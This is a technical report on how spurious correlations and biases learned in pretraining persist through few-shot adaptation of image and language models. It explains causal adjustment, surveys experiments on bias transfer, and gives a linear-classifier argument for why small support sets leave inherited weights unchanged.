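# Spurious correlations inherited from pretraining in few-shot learning

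## What are few-shot learning, spurious correlation and confounding?

Few-shot learning means training a classifier from a handful of labelled examples, sometimes only one per class. These are too few to teach a model to process images or text from scratch, so developers start with a model that has already been trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and adapt it to the new task. The adapted model inherits much useful knowledge, but it can also inherit associations that held in the pretraining data and do not hold in the new task. The few new examples may not be enough to correct them.

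*Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty using the example of a classifier that must tell lions from dogs after seeing five photographs of each. Most of the dogs in those photographs happen to stand on yellow grass. The classifier then labels a new photograph of a lion on yellow grass as a dog.

### Learning a task from a few examples

The ten labelled photographs in this example form the support set, and the new photograph is a query. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each, so this one is "2-way 5-shot". Accuracy depends heavily on which photographs are in the support set, so researchers average it over many randomly drawn tasks. Yue and colleagues, for example, averaged over 2,000 five-way tasks.

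In classic few-shot learning, researchers pretrain a model on one set of classes and test it on another, with no overlap. Models pretrained on web data rarely meet that condition. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025) examined CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to place matching images and texts close together. CLIP can classify a photograph without labelled examples by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a lion". Kravets and colleagues shrank the weights that mattered most for a benchmark's classes, so that CLIP no longer recognised those classes, and then ran 13 few-shot methods on the altered model. The average accuracy of one method, CoOp, which learns a better text prompt from the examples, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. Because shrinking the weights might have done unintended damage, they also trained CLIP models from scratch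 with and without certain classes, and saw a similar trend. Much of what looks like learning from a few examples is therefore recall of classes learned in pretraining, and a model that learned to recognise lions in pretraining may also have learned to associate them with the places where they are usually photographed.

There are several ways to adapt a pretrained model. In an image classifier, the pretrained network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called its features, and a last layer turns the features into a score for each class. A linear probe keeps the network frozen and trains only a new last layer on the support set; some papers call this fixed-feature transfer. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, so the features can change. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Yue and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for any training on the support set, and in their fine-tuning experiments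 they trained classifiers on the network's pooled output, which is much closer to a linear probe.

Meta-learning adds a training stage between pretraining and the new task. The developer splits the pretraining data into many small tasks, each with its own support set and query set, and trains the model to do well on the queries after learning from the support set. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes two families of meta-learning methods. Optimization-based methods, of which MAML is the best known, learn starting weights that need only a few small updates to fit a new task. Metric-based methods learn a space in which they can classify a query by its distance from the labelled examples.

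Large language models also allow in-context learning, which changes no weights. The user writes a prompt containing the labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by the query, and takes the label to which the model assigns the highest probability as the answer.

### Core features, spurious features and counterexamples

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label, such as the shape of the animal. A spurious feature, such as the colour of the grass here, is correlated with the label in some data but does not determine it. A counterexample is a labelled example in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. A lion on yellow grass in the support set would have been a counterexample to the rule "yellow grass means dog".

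If two rules agree on every demonstration, the labels cannot show which one is right. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) chose demonstrations on which two rules, h₁ and h₂, always agree, for example "the review is positive" and "the review is about a film". They then tested the model only on inputs where the rules disagree, such as a positive review of a restaurant, and counted how often its answers matched each rule. The two shares add up to one, and a share far from one half shows a preference that cannot have come from the labels. When the preference comes from pretraining, it is part of the pretraining prior, which is the prediction or rule that a pretrained model favours before it sees the support set.

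The word "spurious" has more than one meaning in this literature. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the correlation arises from coincidence or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, so an engineer could still use it to predict the tide. In a first round of 65 papers on machine learning, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a person would use, or does harm.

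Formal definitions vary in the same way. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting spurious correlations with generated images, defines core features as those that causally determine the label. Its example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour determines whether a person is labelled blond, but most of the blond people are women with long hair. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a core feature as one that, given the label, has the same distribution in training and testing, and a spurious feature as one that does not. Zheng and colleagues call an attribute spurious for a class if some images of the class show it and others do not. This is easy to check automatically but too broad, since a bird's tail would count as spurious if one photograph cropped it out. The grass is spurious under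 all of these definitions. Where they disagree, this report uses whether the feature determines the label as the test.

### Where the misleading association comes from

Discussions of the lion and the dog tend to conflate three problems: a correlation in the pretraining data, a correlation in the support set, and a pretrained representation in which grass is easier to use than shape. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

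Correlations in the pretraining data often reflect patterns in the world, or at least in photographs. People photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model pretrained on ordinary pictures will associate each animal with its setting before it sees any few-shot task.

A correlation in the support set can arise by chance. Suppose half of the photographs in every class show some feature. In a 2-way 1-shot task, the two photographs will differ in that feature half of the time, and the feature will then match their labels perfectly. With five photographs per class, the probability of a perfect split falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. But ResNet-10, the smaller of the two image networks that Yue and colleagues used, describes each photograph with 512 numbers. If these were independent on-off features with no relation to the classes, on average one of them would still separate the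 two classes perfectly. Real features are neither independent nor on-off, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Selection can also introduce spurious correlations into the support set. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trace many spurious correlations to how people collect data, for instance when one combination of class and background is far more common than the rest. Zheng and colleagues create such correlations deliberately to test classifiers, by picking support images so that every image of a class shares one attribute that no image of the other classes has. Collecting more labeled photographs dilutes a chance correlation if they are drawn at random, but repeats the bias if they come from a biased source.

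Whether a model relies on a feature also depends on how easily the model can use it. Ye and colleagues explain that standard training minimises the average error, an objective that does not distinguish spurious features from core ones, so a model will rely on a spurious feature if it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. The researchers generated artificial data with a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable, then made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut even when it was less reliable than the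 core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. Similarly, when a standard image network was trained on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, it relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. The artificial training sets held 3,200 examples, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the bias found with them.

The researchers in those experiments set availability through the input, but in few-shot learning, pretraining sets much of it. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that two things predict how much a feature influences a language model's decisions: how easily one can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. *What shapes feature representations?*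 (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that networks actively suppress features they do not use for their training task, though traces often remain, and suggested that pretraining may in this way weaken features that a later task needs.

In the example of the lion on yellow grass, the model learned to link dogs with yellow grass from the support set, not from its pretraining labels, because lions and dogs were new classes in that task. Pretraining had already given it a robust way to recognise grass and its colour. A model like CLIP, which has very probably seen captioned images of lions on the savannah, might even have inherited an association that pointed to the right answer.

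### Causal graphs

Several accounts of the problem use causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. Its strongest assumptions are its missing arrows, because each one rules out a direct influence. Every larger graph contains some combination of three patterns.

- In a chain, A → B → C, the influence passes through the middle. Smoking deposits tar in the lungs, and the tar promotes cancer.
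- In a fork, A ← B → C, one cause has two effects. A well-known X-ray classifier, which Bell and Wang discuss, learned to predict pneumonia from the position of a metal token that technicians place in the picture. Hospitals differed in where they put the token and in how many of their patients had pneumonia.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, two causes share an effect. Yue and colleagues give the example of a paper whose acceptance depends on both quality and luck.

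Two variables at the ends of a chain or a fork are normally correlated, and holding the middle variable fixed removes the correlation along that path. Within a single hospital, for example, the position of the token would carry no information about pneumonia. But controlling for more variables is not always safer, because holding a collider fixed can create a correlation between its causes. Quality and luck may be unrelated among all submitted papers but are correlated among the accepted ones, since a weak paper that got in was probably lucky. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) adds that holding fixed any later effect of a collider also opens the path between its causes.

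The common cause in a fork is a confounder, which makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. A back-door path from X to Y is any path between them that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. An open back-door path produces correlation between X and Y that is not part of X's effect on Y. Yue and colleagues treat pretrained knowledge as Z, a common cause of a photograph's features and its label.

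This is why causal analysis needs two kinds of probability. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X equals x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x in every case. Pneumonia is more probable when the token is in a certain corner, but moving the token there doesn't cause pneumonia. In the graph, the do-operator corresponds to deleting only the arrows that point into X.

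### Back-door adjustment, with numbers

An experimenter can delete those arrows in reality, by assigning X at random. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, showed when observational data can take the place of the experiment. A set of variables Z is sufficient if it contains no effect of X, direct or indirect, and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. The causal effect is then

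P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

In words, we measure the association separately for each value of Z, then average the results, weighting each value by its share of the whole population. The ordinary P(Y | X = x) is also an average over Z, but it weights each value by its share among the cases with X = x, which differs from its share of the population because the confounder Z affects X.

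*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, describes a case in which 700 patients chose whether to take a drug. Sex affected both their choice and their chance of recovery.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
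| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Taken together, the patients who used the drug did worse by about five percentage points. Yet men did better with it, and so did women. The totals mislead because three quarters of the drug's users were women, who recovered less often with or without it. Men made up 357 of the 700 patients, a share of 0.51, and women 0.49. The adjusted recovery rates are therefore

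with the drug: 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.832
without the drug: 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.782

and the drug raises recovery by about five points. The raw and the adjusted association are almost the same size and have opposite signs.

One cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which variables belong in Z. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell also consider a version in which the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study. The drug affects recovery partly by changing blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the effect one wants to measure, and the totals give the right answer. One can tell the two cases apart only from the graph, which comes from knowledge about the subject.

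Adjustment also requires what Bulbulia calls positivity, which means that every value of X must have some chance of occurring at every value of Z. If no man had taken the drug, the first cell of the table would be empty and the sum could not be computed. Small support sets often leave many cells empty. Separating the contribution of an animal's shape from that of the grass requires both shapes on both colours of grass. If all five dogs stand on yellow grass and all five lions on green, the support set lacks dogs on green grass and lions on yellow, which are the counterexamples to the correlation between animal and grass colour.

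### When nobody can observe the confounder

Back-door adjustment needs data on the confounder, and outsiders rarely know what is in the pretraining data of a commercial model. Front-door adjustment offers a way round this if X affects Y only through an intermediate variable M that one can measure. Pearl's illustration is smoking, tar and lung cancer, with a hypothetical gene that causes both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Nobody has measured the gene. But it does not affect tar except through smoking, so the observed link between smoking and tar is causal. The link between tar and cancer does have a back-door path, through smoking and the gene, and holding smoking fixed blocks it. Putting the two steps together gives

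P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(M = m | X = x) Σ_x′ P(Y = y | X = x′, M = m) P(X = x′),

where x′ runs over all values of X. The formula fails if smoking also causes cancer by a route other than tar, or if the gene affects tar directly. Bulbulia remarks that researchers rarely use the method in practice, because it is hard to find an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect.

Another way to deal with confounding is to use an instrumental variable, which changes X, affects Y only through X, and shares no common cause with Y. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide which patients to offer a drug, and some of them decline it. Those who take the drug may differ from those who refuse it in unrecorded ways, but the coin toss is unrelated to any of these differences. If the offer raises the share of patients who take the drug by 50 percentage points and the recovery rate by 5, and if the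 drug works equally well for everyone, then taking it raises the chance of recovery by 5/50, or 10 percentage points. This method assumes that the instrument acts only through X, which the data usually cannot confirm. Yue and colleagues apply the idea to training examples. They argue that a photograph's identity works as an instrument when there are many photographs, but not when there are so few that a model can trace the features back to the individual picture.

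## Do biases learned in pretraining survive adaptation to a new task?

Pretrained knowledge can act as a confounder only if it still shapes a model's predictions after adaptation. Researchers test this by adapting a pretrained model with a known bias to a task in which the bias is useless, then checking whether the bias remains. It does in most of the experiments below, although full fine-tuning on suitable data can greatly reduce it. The image experiments mostly use hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, far more than a few-shot task provides, so more bias would probably survive adaptation to a support set of ten photographs.

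### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a bias in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They added a yellow square to some of the pictures in its 118 dog classes without changing the labels, so a model pretrained on these pictures could learn to treat the square as a sign of a dog. They pretrained one ResNet-18, a small image network, on the altered collection and another on the original. Then they adapted both to other classification tasks whose training photographs contained no yellow squares.

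Their measure is the attack success rate, a name borrowed from computer security, where an attacker might plant such a trigger on purpose:

ASR = Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y].

Here x is a test photograph with the true label y, C is the classifier, and T adds the square. The rate is the share of correctly classified photographs that the model gets wrong once the square is added. A square can cause errors even in a model trained without squares, for instance by covering something important, so the rate means little unless compared with the rate for the model pretrained on the original pictures.

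With a linear probe, the model pretrained on the altered pictures had the higher rate across the target datasets. With full fine-tuning, the difference was smaller but remained. Salman and colleagues plot these rates but do not give the numbers. In a task without dogs, the square cannot push the answer towards "dog", but the pretrained features still respond to it because training on photographs without squares does not penalize that response. The new last layer then turns the response into some wrong answer.

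Salman and colleagues also varied the share of dog pictures that carried the square. A larger share made the original model more sensitive to the square, but they found no clear trend in the adapted model. A developer who finds that a bias is weak in a pretrained model therefore cannot assume that it will be weak after adaptation. When they repeated the basic experiment with other architectures and the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, all the networks inherited the bias under a linear probe, but under full fine-tuning they seemed more robust than ResNet-18. The full fine-tuning results for ResNet-18 may therefore make the problem look worse than it is for other networks.

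Next they tried to correct the bias by adding the square to the target training photographs equally across all classes, so that it carried no information about the label. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning, but did not fully remove it with a linear probe.

### Biases in ordinary photographs

A yellow square is an artificial cue, and a network can probably stop using it without losing anything useful. Salman and colleagues therefore ran similar experiments with people, faces and everyday objects.

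In the first experiment, the task was to tell cats from dogs in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The pretraining pictures were chosen so that dogs appeared with people and cats did not. The model was then adapted on 485 cats and 485 dogs, with no people in any picture. It remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether it was adapted with a linear probe or full fine-tuning. The adaptation pictures could not have corrected this, since they contained neither examples nor counterexamples of the association.

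The second experiment did produce counterexamples. The task was to label celebrity faces from CelebA as old or young, and the pretraining set contained 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. A comparison model was pretrained on 2,500 of each. After adaptation on women only, half of them old and half young, the first model was still more likely to label men old and women young. Salman and colleagues then adapted it on a balanced set of 10,000 faces, with 2,500 in each group. Even with full fine-tuning, it was still more sensitive to gender than the comparison model. So balanced data and trainable layers, which together had removed the yellow square bias, did not remove the link between age and gender. Perhaps this is because hair, skin and face shape are cues to both, so a network cannot ignore the cues to gender without becoming worse at judging age.

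In their third experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for biases that standard ImageNet models already have, rather than planting one. Pasting a yellow disc onto a photograph shifts such a model towards the answer "tennis ball", and a wire pattern shifts it towards "chainlink fence". They adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and neither of these classes, and pasted the disc or the wire pattern onto all the test pictures. The model's predictions concentrated on particular classes, with both a linear probe and full fine-tuning, whereas the predictions of models trained only on CIFAR-10 stayed spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The wire pattern had the same effect after transfer to datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes. Even 50,000 labelled pictures seem to do little to remove a bias if they are unrelated to it.

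### Overwriting the bias with better data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained all layers of a larger network, ResNet-50, and used target sets ranging from 16 images to all of CelebA, though most of their results come from sets of 128 to 5,000 images.

They first asked how often a model inherits a bias. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, so that its features would be full of gender cues, and three comparison networks to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often a model predicts an attribute in photographs that lack it. For seven of the attributes, the network pretrained on gender was no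 more biased than the comparison networks. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), it was more biased than all three.

A strong correlation between the attribute and gender in the fine-tuning data made inheritance more likely. So did low salience, meaning that the network could learn gender more easily than the attribute itself. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that are easier to extract. With more examples, the choice of pretrained network stopped making a difference, at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags.

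More data did not always narrow the difference between the networks. The difference grew when Wang and Russakovsky went from 1,000 to 10,000 images in a version of MS-COCO that they had selected for strong links between objects and gender. They suggest that the model kept gaining from these links because they were so strong.

Wang and Russakovsky tested the correction on widely used pretrained models, including MoCo, which learns from unlabelled images. Women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in the test data. The researchers left the test data unchanged and raised this share in the 1,024 training images, either by bringing in new images or by giving more weight to some existing ones. The table shows the results for MoCo. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random face with eyebags above a random face without them, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gap of −0.46 means that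 the model wrongly reported eyebags 46 percentage points more often in men than in women.

| Women among training faces with eyebags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Replacing men with women in one tenth of the images with eyebags cut the gap by about two fifths without reducing accuracy. Replacing another tenth nearly closed the gap but slightly reduced accuracy. Results on MS-COCO were noisier but similar. For chair recognition with 5,000 training images, raising the share of women from 20% to 40% shrank the gap from −0.024 to −0.002 and left the AUC at 0.84. Shrinking the gap for the CelebA attributes took larger shifts when there were only 128 training images.

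At 20%, the fine-tuning set associates eyebags with men, so the gap of −0.46 combines bias from MoCo's pretraining with bias from the new data. The experiment shows that a developer can compensate for the combined bias by choosing the fine-tuning data well, but not that the network has lost the pretrained association. The method requires the developer to know which attribute to balance and to have labels for it.

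Wang and Russakovsky found the same pattern for objects that were rare in pretraining. They fine-tuned models on 128 images of 15 household objects. Of these images, 10% came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, and the rest came from MS-COCO, whose pictures come largely from richer regions. On Dollar Street test images, a model pretrained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 8.4%, compared with 13.1% for a model pretrained on a more geographically diverse collection. Raising the share of Dollar Street images to 20%, or about 13 more of them, increased the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%.

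### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies found that models inherit biases, and both found cases in which full fine-tuning on better data removed most or all of the bias. Salman and colleagues stress that a balanced target set may not be enough, while Wang and Russakovsky stress that modest changes to the target data are often enough. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference to frozen layers. They are right about the yellow square, since the same balanced data removed that bias with full fine-tuning but not with a linear probe.

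In the CelebA result, the link between age and gender survived full fine-tuning on balanced data, so frozen layers cannot explain it. Nor can the amount of data, since Salman and colleagues used 10,000 faces and Wang and Russakovsky needed only 1,024. A more likely explanation is what the models learned in pretraining. Salman and colleagues pretrained their model on the same task it was later fine-tuned for, and it learned the wrong rule there. Wang and Russakovsky's MoCo model had learned general features and no rule about eyebags, so there was less to undo. The two studies also set different standards. Salman and colleagues tested whether their model was still more sensitive to the spurious feature than a model that had never had the bias, and a model with a gap of −0.05 might well fail that test.

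Freezing layers does not always prevent a model from overcoming spurious correlations. Wang and Russakovsky cite Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), who found that retraining only the last layer can be enough. In the comparable experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues had all 130,216 CelebA training images available. A linear probe can apparently succeed if the features keep core and spurious information separate and there is enough data to find the right combination of features.

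Neither study reaches the few-shot range in its main experiments. The smallest target set that Salman and colleagues list has 20 training images per class. In a 5-shot task, the shift from 20% to 40% would mean having two women instead of one among five faces with eyebags, and nothing in these results indicates whether that would be enough. (A later section discusses a correction that used a curated set of 64 examples.)

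### A bias that transfer slightly reduced

Pretraining can also leave a model less biased than training on the target data alone would. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (Bruintjes and van Gemert, 2025) examines how much image classifiers rely on where things are in the picture. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and adds a code to each patch for its position. Bruintjes and van Gemert estimated how much the position codes and the image content each contribute to a prediction, and used the position codes' share of the total as their measure.

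Bruintjes and van Gemert measured a position bias of about 0.2, which they call medium-low, in a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They then fine-tuned it on five datasets and compared it with the same network trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models had slightly less position bias. The researchers speculate that a pretrained model's use of position does not readjust easily to new data. They trained each model only once, so the small difference might be due to chance.

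Whether less position bias is an improvement depends on the task. In SVHN, one of the five datasets, the model must name the middle digit in photographs of house numbers. Position is therefore a core feature, and a pretrained model that uses it too little is at a disadvantage because of its pretraining. In satellite images, a river can appear anywhere, so position does not help predict the label.

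### Term frequency and few-shot accuracy in language models

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) provided the first evidence for language models in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They studied models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then gave the models arithmetic problems with 0 to 16 worked examples in the prompt. Their "performance gap" is the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the average accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

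With two examples, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, answered 35.9% of multiplication problems correctly, and the accuracy gap between numbers common and rare in the pretraining data was 77.6 percentage points. With 16 examples, accuracy was 40.9% and the gap was 73.3 points. In a harder task, the model had to infer from the examples that "#" meant addition. Between 2 and 16 examples, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 26.2% and the gap grew from 18.1 to 38.5 points, so the added examples helped mostly with common numbers. Part of this growth is due to the low starting accuracy, though, because a model that gets almost everything wrong cannot have a large gap. In the easiest task, converting decades to years by adding a zero, the gap disappeared by the eighth example.

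Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and an obvious possible confounder is that small and round numbers are both more common in text and easier to multiply. The models are also weak by current standards, and today's systems do this arithmetic easily. Frequency effects persist, however. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measured how well language models recognise grammatical sentences as the words become rarer. In the worst-affected construction, six models' average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 90.5% with common words to 72.6% with the rarest. The paper interprets such drops as an interaction between rare words and particular constructions rather than a pure loss of grammatical knowledge.

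Unlike the colour of the grass, rarity does not favour one label over another, so it is not a spurious feature in the same sense. These results show that the pretraining data affect how well a model applies a rule from the prompt, but not that the model inherits a wrong rule.

### Co-occurrence in image captions

Counts of which things appear together come closer to the problem of the animal and its background. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million images with captions on which researchers have trained versions of CLIP. To separate the frequency of a pair from the frequency of its members, they used pointwise mutual information:

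PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

If two words each appear in 1% of captions and occur independently, they should appear together in 0.01% of captions. If they appear together in 0.1%, which is ten times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 10.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class together with some other object, and tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (r = 0.97), and it was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. This difference shrank only from 14.8 points in the smallest version of CLIP to 13.4 in the largest. Because generated images of unusual pairs might be unusual in other ways, Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation was weaker (r = 0.75), but the difference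 was still 10 points.

They then tested whether adaptation removes the effect. Full fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects cut the difference from 10 points to 1 on new photographs of the same kind. On the generated images, it reduced the difference hardly more than fine-tuning on unedited photographs did. The model had learned to handle pasted objects, but apparently still depended just as much on familiar combinations. Developers who test a correction only on the type of image used to make it may therefore overestimate how well it works.

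The effect also appears in larger systems that use CLIP as a component. LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, answered questions more accurately when the concepts in them often occur together (r = 0.70 and 0.62 on two benchmarks). It also tended to answer "yes" to questions about such concepts whether or not "yes" was correct, so the co-occurrence favored the wrong answer when the correct one was "no".

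Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, traced gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion to the same data. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of some 200 million people in the images. A linear fit on how often each gender appears with particular categories in the captions predicted 60–70% of the bias in the two models. This result is also correlational and concerns the models before any adaptation, but it indicates that much of their bias follows from how often genders and categories appear together.

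### Bias transfer under prompting

In-context learning changes no weights, so it might leave pretrained biases intact. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting* with sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late". For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model links it to a male pronoun than to a female one. They measured this first from the probabilities the model assigns to continuations of the bare sentence, then from its answers to a multiple-choice question with either no demonstrations or three. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the biases before and after prompting was at least 0.94. Two models without instruction training gave similar results. The correlation was weaker for some other traits, such as nationality (at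 least 0.42) and religion (at least 0.69).

A high correlation means that the same occupations stay the most biased, in the same direction, but the size of the bias can still change. If prompting halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation would be perfect. Prompting reduced average bias in Llama 3 70B from 22.0% to 9.9% without demonstrations and to 11.2% with three. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, three demonstrations cut bias from 27.7% to 5.6% in sentences whose grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to. Bias stayed at 46% in ambiguous sentences, so the pretraining prior mainly determines the answer when the input leaves it open.

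Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 demonstrations. Average bias was 30.6% with 100 demonstrations that followed gender stereotypes and 20.6% with 100 that went against them. It fell to 15.1% when the demonstrations that went against stereotypes also focused on the occupations with the most bias. Yet the correlation between the resulting biases and the original ones never dropped below 0.90. With the focused demonstrations, the bias often changed direction in unambiguous sentences, while in ambiguous ones it shrank but kept its direction.

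Instructions were no more dependable. Telling Llama 3 8B that the usual stereotypes are reversed turned the correlation negative (−0.62), but the same instruction left it at 0.87 in Falcon 40B. Most earlier studies of language models had found little relation between bias before and after adaptation. Those studies used fine-tuning, often on an older type of model that fills in missing words. Sivakumar and colleagues suspect that measuring bias differently before and after adaptation also hid some of the relation.

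## Why can a small labelled set fail to correct them?

Training on a support set removes a pretrained association only if it changes the weights that encode the association, and some examples don't change those weights. A small support set may contain no counterexamples, or too few to outweigh a strong pretrained association. Even with counterexamples, the model may keep relying on a spurious feature if it is much easier to use than the core feature.

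### Weights that the examples leave unchanged

In a simple example, a linear classifier tells lions from dogs using two features. The core feature is the animal's shape, which equals 1 for a lion and −1 for a dog. The spurious feature is the background, which equals 1 for savannah, −1 for a lawn and 0 for a blank wall. The classifier predicts "lion" if the weighted sum of the features is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Pretraining has given the core feature a weight of 0 and the spurious feature a weight of 2, so the prediction depends only on the background.

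Now train it on two photographs: a lion in front of a blank wall, which is (1, 0) with label 1, and a dog in front of a blank wall, which is (−1, 0) with label −1. With squared loss, an example x with label y changes the weights w by

Δw = −η (w·x − y) x,

where w·x is the current score and η is a small learning rate. The change is always a multiple of x. The background is 0 in both photographs, so its weight stays at 2 while the core weight rises to 1. The trained classifier, (1, 2), scores both of its examples perfectly. But it gives a dog on the savannah, (−1, 1), a score of 1 and calls it a lion. A thousand more animals in front of blank walls would not change this, whereas adding that one dog to the support set brings the weights to (1, 0), which is the right rule.

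More often, each animal appears in its usual place. A lion on the savannah is (1, 1) and a dog on a lawn is (−1, −1), so every update is a multiple of (1, 1). The two weights rise or fall by the same amount until they add up to 1, so their final values depend on their starting values.

| Starting weights | Labelled examples | Final weights | Score for a dog on the savannah |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | Both animals, blank walls | (1, 2) | 1 (wrong) |
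| (0, 2) | The same, plus a dog on the savannah | (1, 0) | −1 (right) |
| (0, 2) | Lion on savannah, dog on lawn | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2 (wrong) |
| (2, 0) | Lion on savannah, dog on lawn | (1.5, −0.5) | −2 (right) |

When the training examples are a lion on the savannah and a dog on the lawn, training does not change the score for a dog on the savannah. Pretraining alone determines which rule the classifier applies to that image.

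If a support set has fewer examples than the classifier has features, the updates can only combine the examples, so the weights stay unchanged in every direction perpendicular to all of them. Ten photographs described by 512 numbers each span at most 10 dimensions, so the weights stay unchanged in at least 502. Salman and colleagues used this argument to explain how a bias can survive transfer.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, turned the argument into a theorem about logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. Their Theorem 4.1 has two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W that has fewer dimensions than the full space, and the logistic loss, Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), must have a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then converges to

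ŵ = w* + proj_W⊥ w_init.

Here w* lies in W and depends only on the training data, while the second term is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to W. The formula holds because the loss has a single lowest point within W, which gradient descent finds from any start. The gradient has no component perpendicular to W, so training leaves that part of the starting weights unchanged. Pretraining therefore affects the final classifier's output only on inputs outside W, where the effect can be large.

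Few-shot tasks usually violate the second condition. If some linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss, so the loss has no minimum. Ten photographs with 512 features are almost always separable. The updates still stay within the span of the examples, but the weights inside the span keep growing, and with unlimited training they would outweigh the inherited ones. They grow only roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so in practice the inherited weights still matter. Squared loss, which the table uses, always has a minimum and leads to the same formula.

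The theorem also applies only to weights that start from pretrained values. A linear probe's last layer is new, so any inherited bias comes from the frozen features, as with the yellow square. In full fine-tuning, each layer's weights change only in the directions of that layer's inputs. Those inputs change as the earlier layers learn, so the theorem is only a guide to how deep networks behave.

### Testing the theorem on images

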